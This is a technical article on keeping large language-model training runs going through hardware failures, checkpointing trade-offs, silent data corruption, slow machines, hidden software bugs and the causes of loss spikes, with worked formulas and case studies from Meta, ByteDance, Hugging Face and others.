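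A failure may come from the code rather than the hardware, because engineers keep changing the training program during a run that lasts for months. Wan and colleagues traced one month's incidents in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. The code caused 41 of the 62 crashes from illegal memory access, which broken memory chips can also cause, and five of the 26 hangs. Engineers therefore can't tell from the symptom alone whether to replace a machine or look for a bug.

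ByteRobust responds by trying simpler remedies first. It removes any machine that live checks clearly identify as faulty. Failing that, it stops the job, runs standard tests and replaces any machines that fail. If every machine passes, it restarts the job unchanged in case the fault was temporary. If the job crashes again, it goes back to the previous version of the code, and the developers look for the bug while training continues. If that doesn't help, it divides the machines into groups and reruns a smaller job on each group until it finds the faulty machines.

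Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, 33% of failures were resolved by removing a machine after live checks, 23% by a plain restart and 9% by a code rollback. Only 1% needed the group tests. Experienced engineers usually keep this kind of knowledge about what to try, and in what order, in their heads, but it is now published. The paper also describes a smaller trick of the same kind, in which code changes that are not urgent wait up to 24 hours for the next failure, so that one restart both recovers the run and applies the changes.

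Next, the job needs a replacement machine. ByteRobust keeps spares that have already loaded the software and run self-checks. It uses past failure rates to keep enough spares 99% of the time, which means four for a job on 1,024 machines. Without prepared spares, a team has to resubmit the whole job to the scheduler and wait. On 16,384 GPUs, resubmitting a job just to change its code took nearly 13 minutes, compared with about one minute when ByteRobust reused the existing set-up.

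Then all the machines have to reconnect, load the checkpoint and resume training. Some of this takes longer as the job grows. Meta measured 17 seconds to set up communication among 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds among 98,000. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, because the program has to compile code and fetch data, while a normal step takes about 20 seconds. A full restart with 98,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes, even after much work to shorten it. Stopping and starting so many GPUs at once also changes the data centre's power draw by tens of megawatts, which strains the electricity grid.

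Finally, the job repeats the steps it had completed since the last checkpoint. How many there are depends on how often the team saves.

### How often to save

Saving often wastes time on saves, and saving rarely wastes time on repeated work. Suppose that each save stops training for a time $c$, that the team saves at intervals of $T$, that the MTTF is $M$, and that each restart takes $R$. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys half an interval of work. The share of time lost is then roughly

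$$L(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{T}{2M} + \frac{R}{M}$$

The last term does not depend on $T$. Setting the derivative of the other two to zero gives the best interval:

$$-\frac{c}{T^2} + \frac{1}{2M} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T^{*} = \sqrt{2cM}$$

Engineers call this the Young–Daly rule, which dates from a 1974 paper. It assumes that failures happen at random and that both $c$ and $T$ are short compared with $M$. At the best interval, saving and repeated work take the same amount of time, and together they take up a fraction $\sqrt{2c/M}$ of the total.

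The table applies the rule to Llama 3's MTTF of 3.1 hours and assumes a restart time of ten minutes. The 2.5-second save time comes from Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, which divided the estimated size of a Llama 3 checkpoint, 4.86 terabytes (12 bytes per parameter), by the two terabytes per second that Meta's storage could accept.

| | 60-second save | 2.5-second save |
|---|---|---|
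| Best interval | 19 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Lost to saving | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Lost to repeated work | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Lost to restarting | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Total | 15.8% | 7.5% |

With a 60-second save, Meta could not have reached 90% effective training time even if restarts had been instant. Its saves must have been much shorter, or have run in the background while training continued. With the 2.5-second save, restarting accounts for most of the lost time, and saving more often would not help.

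Failures are easier to manage on a smaller cluster. On 2,048 GPUs with one failure a day, a 60-second save every 54 minutes would take less than 4% of the run's time, including repeated work, and a half-hour restart would take another 2%. Waiting eight hours for somebody to wake up and restart the job would lose about a third of the day, so automatic restarts matter far more than fast saves at this size.

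Kokolis and colleagues use a similar formula, with the number of nodes and the failure rate in place of $M$:

$$\text{effective training time} \approx \frac{1 - N_{\text{nodes}}\,r_f\left(R + \tfrac{T}{2}\right)}{1 + \tfrac{c}{T}}$$

Here $r_f$ is the number of failures per node-day. They estimate about 90% for RSC-1's long, high-priority jobs on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs. They used real interruptions but assumed five minutes for each save and each restart, because they couldn't reliably measure these across so many jobs. A job on 12,000 of the same GPUs could reach about 90% only if a save took about ten seconds or the failure rate fell from 6.5 to about one per 1,000 node-days.

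A team can ignore the rule for choosing a save interval and still lose little time. On the cluster that Lablup studied, saves took about 18 seconds and sessions ended abnormally every 56.2 hours on average, so the best interval was 45 minutes. For most of the run the team saved every 133 minutes, about three times the best interval. This raised the share of time lost to saving and repeated work only from 1.3% to 2.2%, because the loss changes slowly around the best interval. Saving $k$ times too often or too rarely multiplies the minimum loss by $(k + 1/k)/2$. The measured loss was 0.98 hours of work per failure, fairly close to the expected 1.1 hours. The team later shortened the interval and brought the share of time lost within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum.

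### What went wrong on 504 GPUs

The cluster in Lablup's study trained Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters, in the second half of 2025. Five organisations ran the cluster: a cloud operator, the model's developer, the GPU supplier, the storage supplier, and Lablup, which provided the scheduling software. Sixty of its 63 nodes did the training and three were spares.

Its worst start-up problem came from how the job read its data, not from broken parts. Tests on two to four nodes went well, but on 60 nodes the job took more than eight hours to load its data and start, when it should have taken minutes. The job was reading each file in small scattered pieces instead of long continuous stretches, and requests from 60 nodes at once overwhelmed the part of the storage system that keeps track of files. The training log showed only a delay, and the traffic at each node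 looked normal, so the five organisations found the cause only by comparing their measurements on one timeline. They gave each process its own files and changed how the storage system read ahead and deleted files, which cut start-up to under eight minutes.

Lablup concludes that small tests cannot predict such problems. Meta partly got around this by running its training program on CPUs, with stand-ins for the parts that need a GPU, before its 100,000-GPU cluster was ready. This simulation showed that the machines would take nine seconds to agree on which groups were healthy. Engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds and later measured the same time on the real cluster. The method can't find faults in the GPU code.

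Lablup also looked for early warnings of hardware failure by comparing 751 measurements from each node for ten GPU failures, but found none that reliably stood out beforehand. The strongest signals differed even between two failures of the same kind on the same node. In one GPU, the hardware corrected memory errors more and more often over 55 days, with no error code, until the server could no longer detect the GPU. Nvidia's written guidance that operators can ignore such errors because the hardware corrects them was misleading in this case, and Lablup now recommends watching for a rapid rise.

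Three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of the times a node sat out a 60-node job, often because operators thought it was slow. Operators kept suspect nodes out of the main run by starting small jobs on them, so that the scheduler would count them as busy. This worked, but it also used up the spares, and a restart needs 60 free nodes.

The software could restart a failed job about every ten minutes without human help. Lablup counted 12 chains of these automatic retries. Four chains got training running again, three of them at the first retry. Lablup compares this 33% success rate with 12.5% for jobs that people started by hand, but a chain can include several attempts, while each manual start counts as one. If each successful chain ended with its first success, only four of the 61 automatic retries worked, or about 7%.

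Most of the failed retry chains had a software or network problem that no restart could fix. One failed 30 times in a row after 25 hours of good training. In another case, nobody renewed the GPU licences after technicians replaced some hardware, so the repaired nodes could not rejoin the cluster, and the software kept retrying for hours without enough machines. When automatic retries worked, the median downtime was 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for manual recoveries. Manual recoveries could take as long as 53 hours if the failure came at night or on a weekend. Reloading the data and checkpoint took a median of only 31 minutes, so for this team, a better remedy for each type of failure would have saved more time than faster storage.

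### Making each failure cheaper

ByteRobust, a newer system, saves a checkpoint at every step by copying each machine's share of the model into the memory of other machines while the network is otherwise idle. It places the copies outside the groups of machines that it might remove together, so that a backup isn't lost with the original. In tests on 16,384 GPUs, training paused for 0.02 seconds per save, compared with about 13 seconds with a standard method. A failure then loses at most about one step of work, and there is almost no need to decide how often to save. Wan and colleagues report effective training time of up to 97% for a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. The percentage fell slightly near the end, when the team introduced new code for training on long texts and the code failed several times.

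TierCheck, from Han and colleagues, keeps checkpoints in three places, each for a different kind of failure. If only the program crashes, the job reloads from its own machine's memory. If the machine fails, the job uses a copy in a neighbouring machine's memory. If a whole rack loses power, it uses remote storage, which is slower but safe. To keep frequent checkpoints small, the system usually saves only compressed changes and occasionally saves a full checkpoint. Recovery was 3.6 to 6.9 times as fast as with existing methods after a program crash, and 1.8 to 3.5 times as fast after a machine failure.

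Kim and colleagues observe that many crashes leave the hardware working, but the usual recovery discards everything in the crashed program's memory. In their test on 64 A100s, with in-memory checkpoints and prepared spares, recovery still took 88 seconds, with 35 for set-up and loading and 53 for repeating lost work. Their system, Leto, keeps the model's working state in a separate program, so the state survives when the training program crashes. A second copy of the training program waits on the same GPUs, already connected, and takes over. Leto also keeps extra data to rebuild any damaged pages of memory. With one artificial failure every ten minutes, it recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best alternatives.

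Leto can't help when a machine is actually broken, and estimates of how often that happens vary widely. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 23% of failures in ByteDance's large jobs, but Kim and colleagues cite a study of a 256-GPU system in which it resolved 73%. Neither Leto nor TierCheck has been used in a large run. Han and colleagues tested TierCheck on 16 GPUs, and Kim and colleagues tested Leto on at most 72 and simulated 131,072. The speed-ups may not carry over to thousands of GPUs, given what happened on Lablup's cluster between four nodes and 60.

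### Will failures limit the size of runs?

Epoch AI argues that hardware failures will not stop training runs from growing. Assuming one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, the Llama 3 rate, and a 2.5-second save every four minutes, it calculates that failures and saving took up 2.1% of the Llama 3 run's time. With ordinary storage, it estimates that a job would need about 70 million GPUs before failures arrived as fast as it could save. If the GPUs instead send four copies of each checkpoint to one another's memory, a save takes 0.32 seconds and the limit rises to about 560 million. For larger models on larger clusters, the limit rises into the billions.

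The assumption about saving to memory has held up well. Only Google had shown that it worked in practice when Epoch AI wrote, and ByteDance now does it too. But the 2.1% includes only saving and repeated work, not the time to restart. Epoch AI estimates that loading a Llama 3 checkpoint from storage takes around five minutes. At the same failure rate per GPU, ten-minute restarts would take up half the total time on about 150,000 GPUs. A million GPUs would have a failure every three minutes, so each failure could stall the whole job for only 18 seconds if restarts were to take up no more than 10% of the time.

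In its planning, Meta estimated that a 100,000-GPU job with a failure every 18 minutes and ten minutes to recover would do useful work only 44% of the time. Its solution is to split the job into 10 to 20 copies of the model, each on thousands of GPUs, so that when a machine fails, only its own copy stops. The others continue with a slightly smaller batch. Once the failed copy is repaired, it fetches the current weights from a healthy copy while the rest are working on a step. At the end of that step it contributes a gradient of zero, and all the copies apply the same combined update, which makes them identical again.

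In a trial on 98,000 GPUs, the scheme cut the stall from ten minutes to three, which would raise effective training time to 80%. Tests on 256 GPUs showed no significant harm to the finished model. The gain depends heavily on the failure rate. If each machine in a 100,000-GPU job failed only as often as those in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 80% of the time would be left for training even with ordinary ten-minute restarts.

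## Which faults damage a run without stopping it?

Spare machines and fast restarts help only after a person or program detects a fault. About one in seven of the failures ByteDance counted left no clear error message, but even a hung job is eventually noticeable because it stops making progress. Other faults let the job continue, such as a chip that computes wrong values, a machine that runs slowly, or a bug that weakens the model while the loss keeps falling. A model can even temporarily lose much of its measured ability with no sign of it in the loss curve.

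### Wrong values from a faulty chip

Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without any error message. The cause is usually a defect that appears only at certain temperatures or loads, or after long use. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two estimates of how common it is. Meta blamed it for six of the unplanned stops in 54 days of Llama 3 training, or one every nine days, a count that can't include corruption nobody noticed. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

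One bad chip can affect every GPU in the job because, under data parallelism, all $D$ copies of the model apply the average $\bar g$ of their gradients $g_d$. If one copy's gradient is wrong by an amount $e$, the average becomes

$$\frac{1}{D}\left(\sum_{d=1}^{D} g_d + e\right) = \bar g + \frac{e}{D}$$

Every copy then makes the same wrong update. The copies still match one another exactly, so comparing their weights afterwards reveals nothing.

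The harm depends on the size of the error $e$. Averaging over many copies dilutes a small error, but it doesn't help much when a bit flips in a number's exponent, which can multiply a BF16 value by $2^{128}$. If the result is finite, gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient and the run loses roughly one step's learning. If the result is infinite or undefined, it can spread to every weight almost at once, and the failure will be visible in the loss. Moderate errors that recur over many steps are the hardest to notice.

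Ma and colleagues at Harvard and Amazon studied the effects of real defects using 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained the same model on each bad machine and on a paired healthy one. The software fixed the order of operations, so healthy machines gave bit-for-bit identical results and any difference had to come from the hardware.

Error rates varied widely between machines. One machine got 2.9% of the values wrong in one part of the forward computation. Another got about seven in a quadrillion wrong, and only in one part of the backward computation. Three showed no errors in this test, although they had failed the provider's test. Even on the worst machine, the error in a single step's gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size.

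When the researchers let errors build up during pretraining, the loss on every bad machine stayed nearly identical to that of its healthy partner, but the weights drifted apart. One machine made its first error after 450 steps, and its model then quickly moved away from the healthy one. The weights drifted at about the same rate on most machines, regardless of how often the machines made errors. Ma and colleagues infer that corruption only starts the model on a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how fast the paths separate.

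When a fault leads training to different weights, the resulting model is usually no worse. A second experiment fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions. Models trained on faulty machines mostly scored about as well as the one trained on a healthy machine, and their answers differed from its answers no more than those of a model trained on the same data in a different order. But on one faulty machine, the loss spiked near the end of training on one task, and the finished model scored zero, against 91% for the healthy one. Similar spikes on other machines came earlier, and those models recovered.

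These experiments probably overstate the danger to a large run in one respect, because each model trained entirely on a bad machine, with no healthy copies to dilute the errors. If the worst machine trained only one of 128 copies, its 5.1% error would fall to between 0.04% and 0.5% of the averaged gradient, depending on how closely the copies' gradients agree. However, the experiments may also miss some of the danger, because the pretraining tests were far shorter than a real run.

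### Computing the same thing twice

The provider's own test trains a small language model on each machine and compares the results with stored correct values. The provider runs the test when it installs a machine and again when a customer returns it, but cannot repeat it during a job that lasts for months. Some of the 15 bad machines had passed at first and began to fail only after use in training.

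Checking during the run is harder. One method uses the fact that the column sums of a matrix product can be computed in two ways:

$$\mathbf{1}^{\top}(AB) = (\mathbf{1}^{\top}A)\,B$$

A difference between the two sides can indicate a fault, but in low-precision arithmetic, rounding makes them differ slightly even on a healthy chip. A tolerance wide enough to ignore rounding also lets small errors through. Ma and colleagues found that this check could not reliably detect the corruption on their machines, and concluded that repeating the computation may be the best test.

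Google made Gemini's training system deterministic so that engineers could identify faulty chips. Otherwise, two healthy chips could disagree in the last digits if they added the same numbers in a different order. With a deterministic system, engineers could replay a suspicious step from the same weights and data, and a chip whose results changed was faulty. Google also scanned standby machines for faults.

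Ma and colleagues suggest a similar check that runs even when no one suspects a fault. One extra copy of the model would repeat the work of a different copy at each step, and software would compare the two gradients. With 128 copies, the extra copy would add less than 1% to the hardware, but it would check each of the others only once every 128 steps, so a chip that corrupted one step in a hundred would go unnoticed for about 12,800 steps on average.

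More recent methods try to check only where errors do the most harm. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, studied models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Unlike Ma and colleagues, they saw loss spikes during pretraining, as well as lasting changes to the weights. Their program recomputes the latest step when it detects an update with the typical signs of corruption, which limited the damage.

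*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into two models with about a billion parameters or fewer. In the forward computation, the faults that caused lasting harm were in the part of attention that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. *TrainSDC* recomputes that part and adds two safeguards that need less computation, which together slow training by 1.65% to 6.76%. If corruption occurs every week or two, this adds between about three and 23 hours of training per event, so the protection is worthwhile only if an unprotected event would waste more time than that.

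All these checks can run without a person, but a careful engineer could still be misled. Ma and colleagues found that one of their machines made errors at every step under light monitoring, but almost none when they compared its results after every layer. The extra comparisons left the chip less busy, and the defect appeared mainly under load, so an engineer who responded to a strange result by adding more detailed checks might have concluded that the machine was fine.

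### Slow machines

A slow GPU still gives correct answers, so recomputing its work won't detect the problem. The whole job waits for it at every step, and larger jobs are more likely to include one. If one machine in a thousand is slow, a job on 128 machines has a 12% chance of including at least one. At 1,250 machines, or 10,000 GPUs, the chance is 71%.

Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs. In that study, slow hardware affected 59% of the jobs that used 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed their completion by 35% on average. Lin and colleagues found that badly divided work slowed ByteDance's jobs more often than faulty machines did. These findings can both be true, but the remedies differ, because replacing a machine won't help if the job gives one block of layers too much to do.

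ByteDance described an early way to tell these apart in its 2024 paper on MegaScale, a system for training on more than 10,000 GPUs. Its engineers timed the main operations on every GPU and displayed the times as a heat map, in which slow machines stood out. A few machines took longer over the same computation in one experiment after another, which suggested that the hardware was at fault, not the code. When a job hung, the engineers used records from each GPU to find where it had got stuck, much as Meta's tool does.

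Operators of Lablup's 504-GPU cluster had no timings for each step, so they recognised slow machines only when they noticed that one training session ran at a different speed from another. Without an earlier session for comparison, they would have taken the slow speed for normal.

Ordinary health checks don't solve this, because they mostly test whether a machine works, not how fast it runs. *Guard* (2026) describes a system that monitors each machine's speed during training and separately tests machines before they join a production job. The system cut the variation in step time between runs from 20% to 1%, and in the best case the GPUs did 1.7 times as much useful arithmetic as before. An improvement that large suggests the earlier checks had missed a lot.

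Comparing machines with each other doesn't reveal a fault that slows them all down together. Hugging Face's engineers had such a fault while training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, and the useful comparison was with the same job's speed a few days earlier. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a reader's summary of their account, they first moved the data to fast drives inside the machines, but the speed kept dropping. The program that supplied the data was building an index that grew with the number of training steps. Switching to a more established program fixed the problem.

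### Bugs that leave the loss looking normal

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) mentions a "subtle tensor parallelism bug" that harmed the SmolLM3 model during training without obvious signs, and says the team restarted the run after a trillion tokens. The finished model trained on 11 trillion tokens, so the discarded work was about 9% of a full run.

Under tensor parallelism, each GPU fills its own slice of every layer with random starting values generated from a number called a seed. Because of a bug, the software gave all the GPUs in a group the same seed, so their slices started with the same values.

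A layer split between two GPUs shows why this matters. Suppose GPU $i$ holds the slices $A_i$ and $B_i$, and $f$ is the layer's activation function. The layer's output for an input $x$ is

$$y = f(xA_1)B_1 + f(xA_2)B_2$$

If the two slices have equal weights, so that $A_1 = A_2$ and $B_1 = B_2$, their outputs sum to $2f(xA_1)B_1$. Both slices receive the same gradient, so AdamW updates them in the same way and they stay equal. The layer uses the memory and computing time of its full width but can learn only as much as a layer half as wide. This is the worst case, since small rounding differences between GPUs might slowly separate the slices.

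The loss of such a model still falls smoothly, because a narrower model also learns, though less well. Hugging Face's engineers became suspicious because the model was doing worse than they expected after a trillion tokens. They fixed the bug by adding each GPU's position in its group to the seed. An automatic check for identical slices could have caught the bug before the first step, and training a tiny model with and without tensor parallelism might have exposed it too. Both tests are easy once someone has thought of the possibility. The OPT-175B team had also wasted trials on a tensor-parallelism bug, so tensor parallelism was a known source of trouble.

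While training GPT-4.5, a very large model released in 2025, OpenAI's engineers had several open problems with apparently unrelated symptoms. They voted on the likely cause, and the true one, a bug in a simple summation in PyTorch, "got the least votes". Members of the team described the bug in a recorded conversation that year, and Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes, quotes parts of what they said.

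According to an article by Timewell, the function was torch.sum, which adds up the numbers in an array. It read the wrong part of memory, but only with certain data and on a rarely used code path. The bug crashed the program about once every hundred or thousand steps, so it was not completely silent, but the engineers said the crashes would have been easy to dismiss.

The team at first suspected OpenAI's own, more complicated code. This was reasonable, since a basic function with so many users is much less likely to be wrong than code a company has just written. Somebody found the bug by reading through the code and noticing that the run used the rare path. One correction then removed all the seemingly separate problems. Most of the team had not known from experience where to look, but experience may have made them unwilling to accept an occasional crash they couldn't explain.

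### Sudden drops in test scores

Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that teams run on saved checkpoints, can change sharply when the loss does not. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a temporary drop in its 3.7-billion-parameter model's scores during the first stage of mid-training, which follows pretraining and uses more carefully chosen data. At the checkpoint 20,000 steps into that stage, the model's score fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and by about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with no spike in the loss. By the next checkpoint that the team tested, both scores were higher than before the drop.

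The largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, had smaller drops on two other tests late in mid-training. Those scores also recovered by the next checkpoint, again with no noticeable change in the loss. The team does not give a cause in either case.

One possible explanation is that the loss is averaged over many tokens. Each training step for the smaller model covered about 20 million tokens, while a benchmark score can depend on a handful, such as the letter of the chosen answer or the way the model marks its final number. If the loss on one token in 10,000 suddenly rose by 5, the average loss would rise by only 0.0005, far too little to see. The model might still solve the math problems correctly but present its answers in a form that the scoring program can't parse.

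The evaluation itself may also have failed, with nothing wrong in the model. If the score recovered when the same test was run again on the same checkpoint, the fault was in the evaluation. If it stayed low, reading some of the answers would show whether the model had lost an ability or changed its answer format. The K2 team has published checkpoints from every training stage, so outsiders can investigate such changes.

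The team's automatic monitor could not have detected the drop in benchmark scores, because it tracks only the training loss. Missing the drop did no harm in this case, since rolling back to an earlier checkpoint would have discarded training that turned out to be good. But if the stage had ended at the checkpoint with the drop, the team would have needed the benchmark scores to know that something was wrong.

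### Knowing when to look

When a GPU dies, the job stops and even a beginner knows to investigate, but the faults in this section let the job keep running, so somebody has to suspect a problem first. That is hard to judge. One of OpenAI's engineers estimated that about half of the signs that looked really bad during the GPT-4.5 run turned out to be harmless, and thought a much lower share would have meant the team wasn't looking closely enough. Another compared judging the health of a run from noisy measurements to "reading tea leaves". A newcomer who investigated every oddity would make little progress, but ignoring them all could mean training for weeks on a broken program.

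Much of an experienced engineer's advantage in spotting these faults is knowing what a normal run looks like. Hugging Face's team, for example, had an idea of how well a 3-billion-parameter model should perform after a trillion tokens. Newcomers can now get some of this knowledge from public records. Four of the K2-Horizon models, trained on the same data with matched settings, followed nearly the same loss curve once the team divided each model's loss by its final value. The training logs are public, so a team that copied the recipe could compare its own run with them. It would need to compare the actual loss as well as the shape of the curve. A model with the seed bug behaves like a narrower model, and models of very different sizes produced nearly the same shape, so the faulty model's curve might look normal.

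A scheduler can also run many of the tests automatically, even when nobody suspects a fault. It can retrain a small reference model on idle machines, replay a random step, time every GPU, compare the starting weights, and repeat an evaluation whenever a score falls sharply. A team with no experience could set up all of these from a short document before its first run. This removes much of the advantage of experience for faults that somebody has already seen and described.

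Replaying a training step exposes a faulty chip because the second result differs from the first, but it misses bugs like SmolLM3's seed bug, which give the same wrong result both times. Checking for identical weight slices would be obvious only to people who had heard of that bug. New teams have some protection because they can use public software in which other teams have already found many of the mistakes. They lose part of that protection when they change the software or, like OpenAI with torch.sum, use it in a way that few others have tried.

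## Why does the training loss spike or diverge?

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss that often disappears within a few dozen steps. A divergence is a rise that does not recover unless somebody intervenes. Both are easy to see on the loss curve, but the curve gives little idea of the cause. Researchers have found several mechanisms, and more than one can act in the same run.

Bad data is at most part of the reason the loss spikes. Google's engineers got past each spike in PaLM by skipping 200 to 500 batches of text, but the loss did not spike when they later trained the model on those batches. Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023) conclude in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* that a spike requires both a particular batch and a vulnerable state of the model. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) provides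 similar evidence. When two runs use the same data in the same order but start from different random weights, the small ups and downs of their loss curves match, but their spikes come at different steps.

### AdamW reacts late when gradients grow

When gradients suddenly grow, AdamW's steps become too large for a while because $v$, its running average of squared gradients, is slow to catch up. The default $\beta_2 = 0.999$ makes this delay long.

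Suppose one parameter's gradients have been jumping between about $+0.001$ and $-0.001$, so that $v = 10^{-6}$ and the average gradient $m$ is close to zero. Then a gradient of 0.1 arrives. Leaving out the small constant $\epsilon$ and the start-up corrections,

$$m = 0.1\times 0.1 = 0.01, \qquad v = 0.999\times10^{-6} + 0.001\times 0.1^2 \approx 1.1\times10^{-5}, \qquad \frac{m}{\sqrt v}\approx 3.0$$

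The parameter moves by three times the learning rate. Its typical step before that was about a quarter of the learning rate, because positive and negative gradients mostly canceled out in $m$. If the gradients stay at 0.1, the steps keep growing at first, because $m$ adjusts to them much sooner than $v$ does.

| Steps since the gradients grew | Step size with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | Step size with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ |
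|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, Adam's average of squared gradients covers only about 20 steps, and a parameter's step is never much larger than the learning rate. The loss jumps when a whole layer takes oversized steps together, while one such step in a single parameter does no harm.

*Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) tested this explanation on CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. The test needed a measure of how outdated $v$ was in each layer, and used

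$$\text{RMS}_t = \sqrt{\text{mean}\left(g_t^2 / v_t\right)}$$

$\text{RMS}_t$ is about 1 when $v$ is up to date, and about 30 at the first large gradient in the example above. Out of 30 loss spikes, 28 came one to eight steps after a jump in $\text{RMS}_t$ in the layer that reads the image. A spike at a random moment would have had a 1% chance of falling in that window. There was no such warning in the other layers. Spikes became more common with bigger models and batches and higher learning rates. Lowering $\beta_2$ eliminated them, but lowering it too far slowed learning. Another remedy, update clipping, divides a layer's learning rate by $\text{RMS}_t$ whenever $\text{RMS}_t$ exceeds 1. In the example, it would cut the first step from 3.0 to 0.1.

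The gradients do not have to jump because of an unusual batch. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, describe how steady progress can lead to a spike by itself. (Adam is AdamW without the weight decay.) Picture the loss as a valley with curvature $\lambda$. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ jumps across the valley and lands higher on the other side if $\eta\lambda > 2$, and each further jump takes it higher still. In Adam the effective learning rate is $\eta/\sqrt v$, and averaging the gradients raises the limit, so training is stable only while

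$$\frac{\eta\,\lambda}{\sqrt v} < 2\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1} = 38 \quad\text{for } \beta_1 = 0.9$$

When training goes well, gradients shrink, $v$ shrinks with them, and the left side rises towards the limit. In the simplest case, a single parameter with $\lambda = 1$, Bai and colleagues found that the loss spiked each time $\eta/\sqrt v$ reached about 38, whatever the learning rate. Once it crosses the limit, the gradients start to grow, but $v$ keeps falling because old values dominate it. In one run with $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the effective rate crossed the limit at step 782, and $v$ did not start to bring it back down until step 845. With $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$, $v$ responded quickly enough that the loss only fluctuated slightly.

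Bai and colleagues then trained a language model with 187 million parameters on 100 billion tokens. It had several spikes at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and fewer at lower values. They also looked for a signal that would warn of a spike in advance. The steepest curvature in any direction is a poor signal, because training can continue for some time while it is above the limit. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) reports curvature 5% to 14% above the limit in several directions in a small transformer that did not diverge. Curvature along the gradient works better. In a 10-million-parameter model, it matched all seven spikes once Bai and colleagues required it to stay above the limit for three steps in a row. Their proof covers only the one-parameter case. Measuring curvature also takes too much compute for models much above 200 million parameters, so nobody can yet use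 this signal in a large run.

The usual remedy is to set $\beta_2$ to 0.95 or lower, as many developers of large language models already do. This does not remove all spikes. The four Meta models that Molybog and colleagues studied all used 0.95, and the largest model's loss still spiked repeatedly.

### Layers that have almost stopped learning

Of those four models, the ones with 7 and 30 billion parameters had no spikes, the one with 65 billion had some, and the one with 546 billion had many. Molybog and colleagues offered an early explanation centered on $\epsilon$, the small constant that prevents AdamW from dividing by zero. Its usual value is $10^{-8}$, which makes no difference as long as gradients are much larger than that. In the 546-billion-parameter model, the gradients of some early layers were smaller.

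A steady gradient $g$ moves its parameter by $g/(g+\epsilon)$ learning rates per step. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, that is 0.01 for a gradient of $10^{-10}$ and 0.91 for a gradient of $10^{-7}$, so a layer with tiny gradients hardly moves. Its gradients also point the same way step after step, both because the layer hardly moves and because each gradient is an average over a very large batch. Meanwhile the other layers keep changing. Eventually some batch requires a correction in the early layers, their gradients rise above $\epsilon$, and every weight in those layers moves by almost a full learning rate at once. All the later layers then receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, which makes the gradients larger still. Molybog and colleagues compare this to a chain reaction. It would explain why skipping the batch that sets off the reaction can help.

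The training records fit the theory. Before two spikes examined closely, four layers had gradient norms below $\epsilon$, and the early layers' gradients jumped one step before the loss did. The theory also predicts that updates in a vulnerable layer will cluster around two values, equal in size and opposite in sign. This pattern appeared in some layers of the larger models but not in the two models without spikes. The evidence is still correlational, because nobody trained a second 546-billion-parameter model with a smaller $\epsilon$.

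The mathematical part is weaker. It relies on the claim that a long random vector is almost perpendicular to the vector of its signs, which would mean that AdamW's steps no longer go downhill. If the vector's entries follow a normal distribution, the angle is only about 37 degrees, so the steps would still go broadly downhill. The theory also doesn't explain why the loss recovers from some spikes and not from others.

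If the theory is right, a smaller $\epsilon$ should help. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a very high learning rate. Reducing $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-15}$ lowered the loss, and raising it to $10^{-6}$ made the model diverge. Yet Bai and colleagues stopped a spike in a small network by raising $\epsilon$ to 0.1. The right direction depends on the cause of the instability. A large $\epsilon$ caps the effective learning rate $\eta/(\sqrt v+\epsilon)$, which helps when steps are too big, but it also freezes any layer whose gradients are far smaller than $\epsilon$.

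### Attention logits that grow too large

To determine which earlier tokens to draw on, attention uses a query vector $q_i$ for each position $i$ and a key vector $k_j$ for each position $j$, both of length $d$. The model multiplies them to get an attention logit,

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}$$

and turns the logits for each position into weights that add up to one. If there are two tokens to choose from and their logits differ by 1, the weights are 73% and 27%. If they differ by 10, the weights are 99.995% and 0.005%. The model then copies from one token and ignores the other. It also finds it hard to change, because the gradient that passes through a weight $a$ is proportional to $a(1-a)$, which here is about 0.00005. Growth speeds up as it goes on, since doubling both the queries and the keys quadruples the logits.

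Dehghani and colleagues encountered this problem in a vision model with 22 billion parameters. Their remedy, QK-norm, rescales every query and key to a standard size before taking their dot product. If each then has size $\sqrt d$, no logit can exceed $\sqrt d\cdot\sqrt d/\sqrt d = \sqrt d$, which is about 11 for 128-dimensional vectors. The model also learns scale factors that can loosen this limit somewhat.

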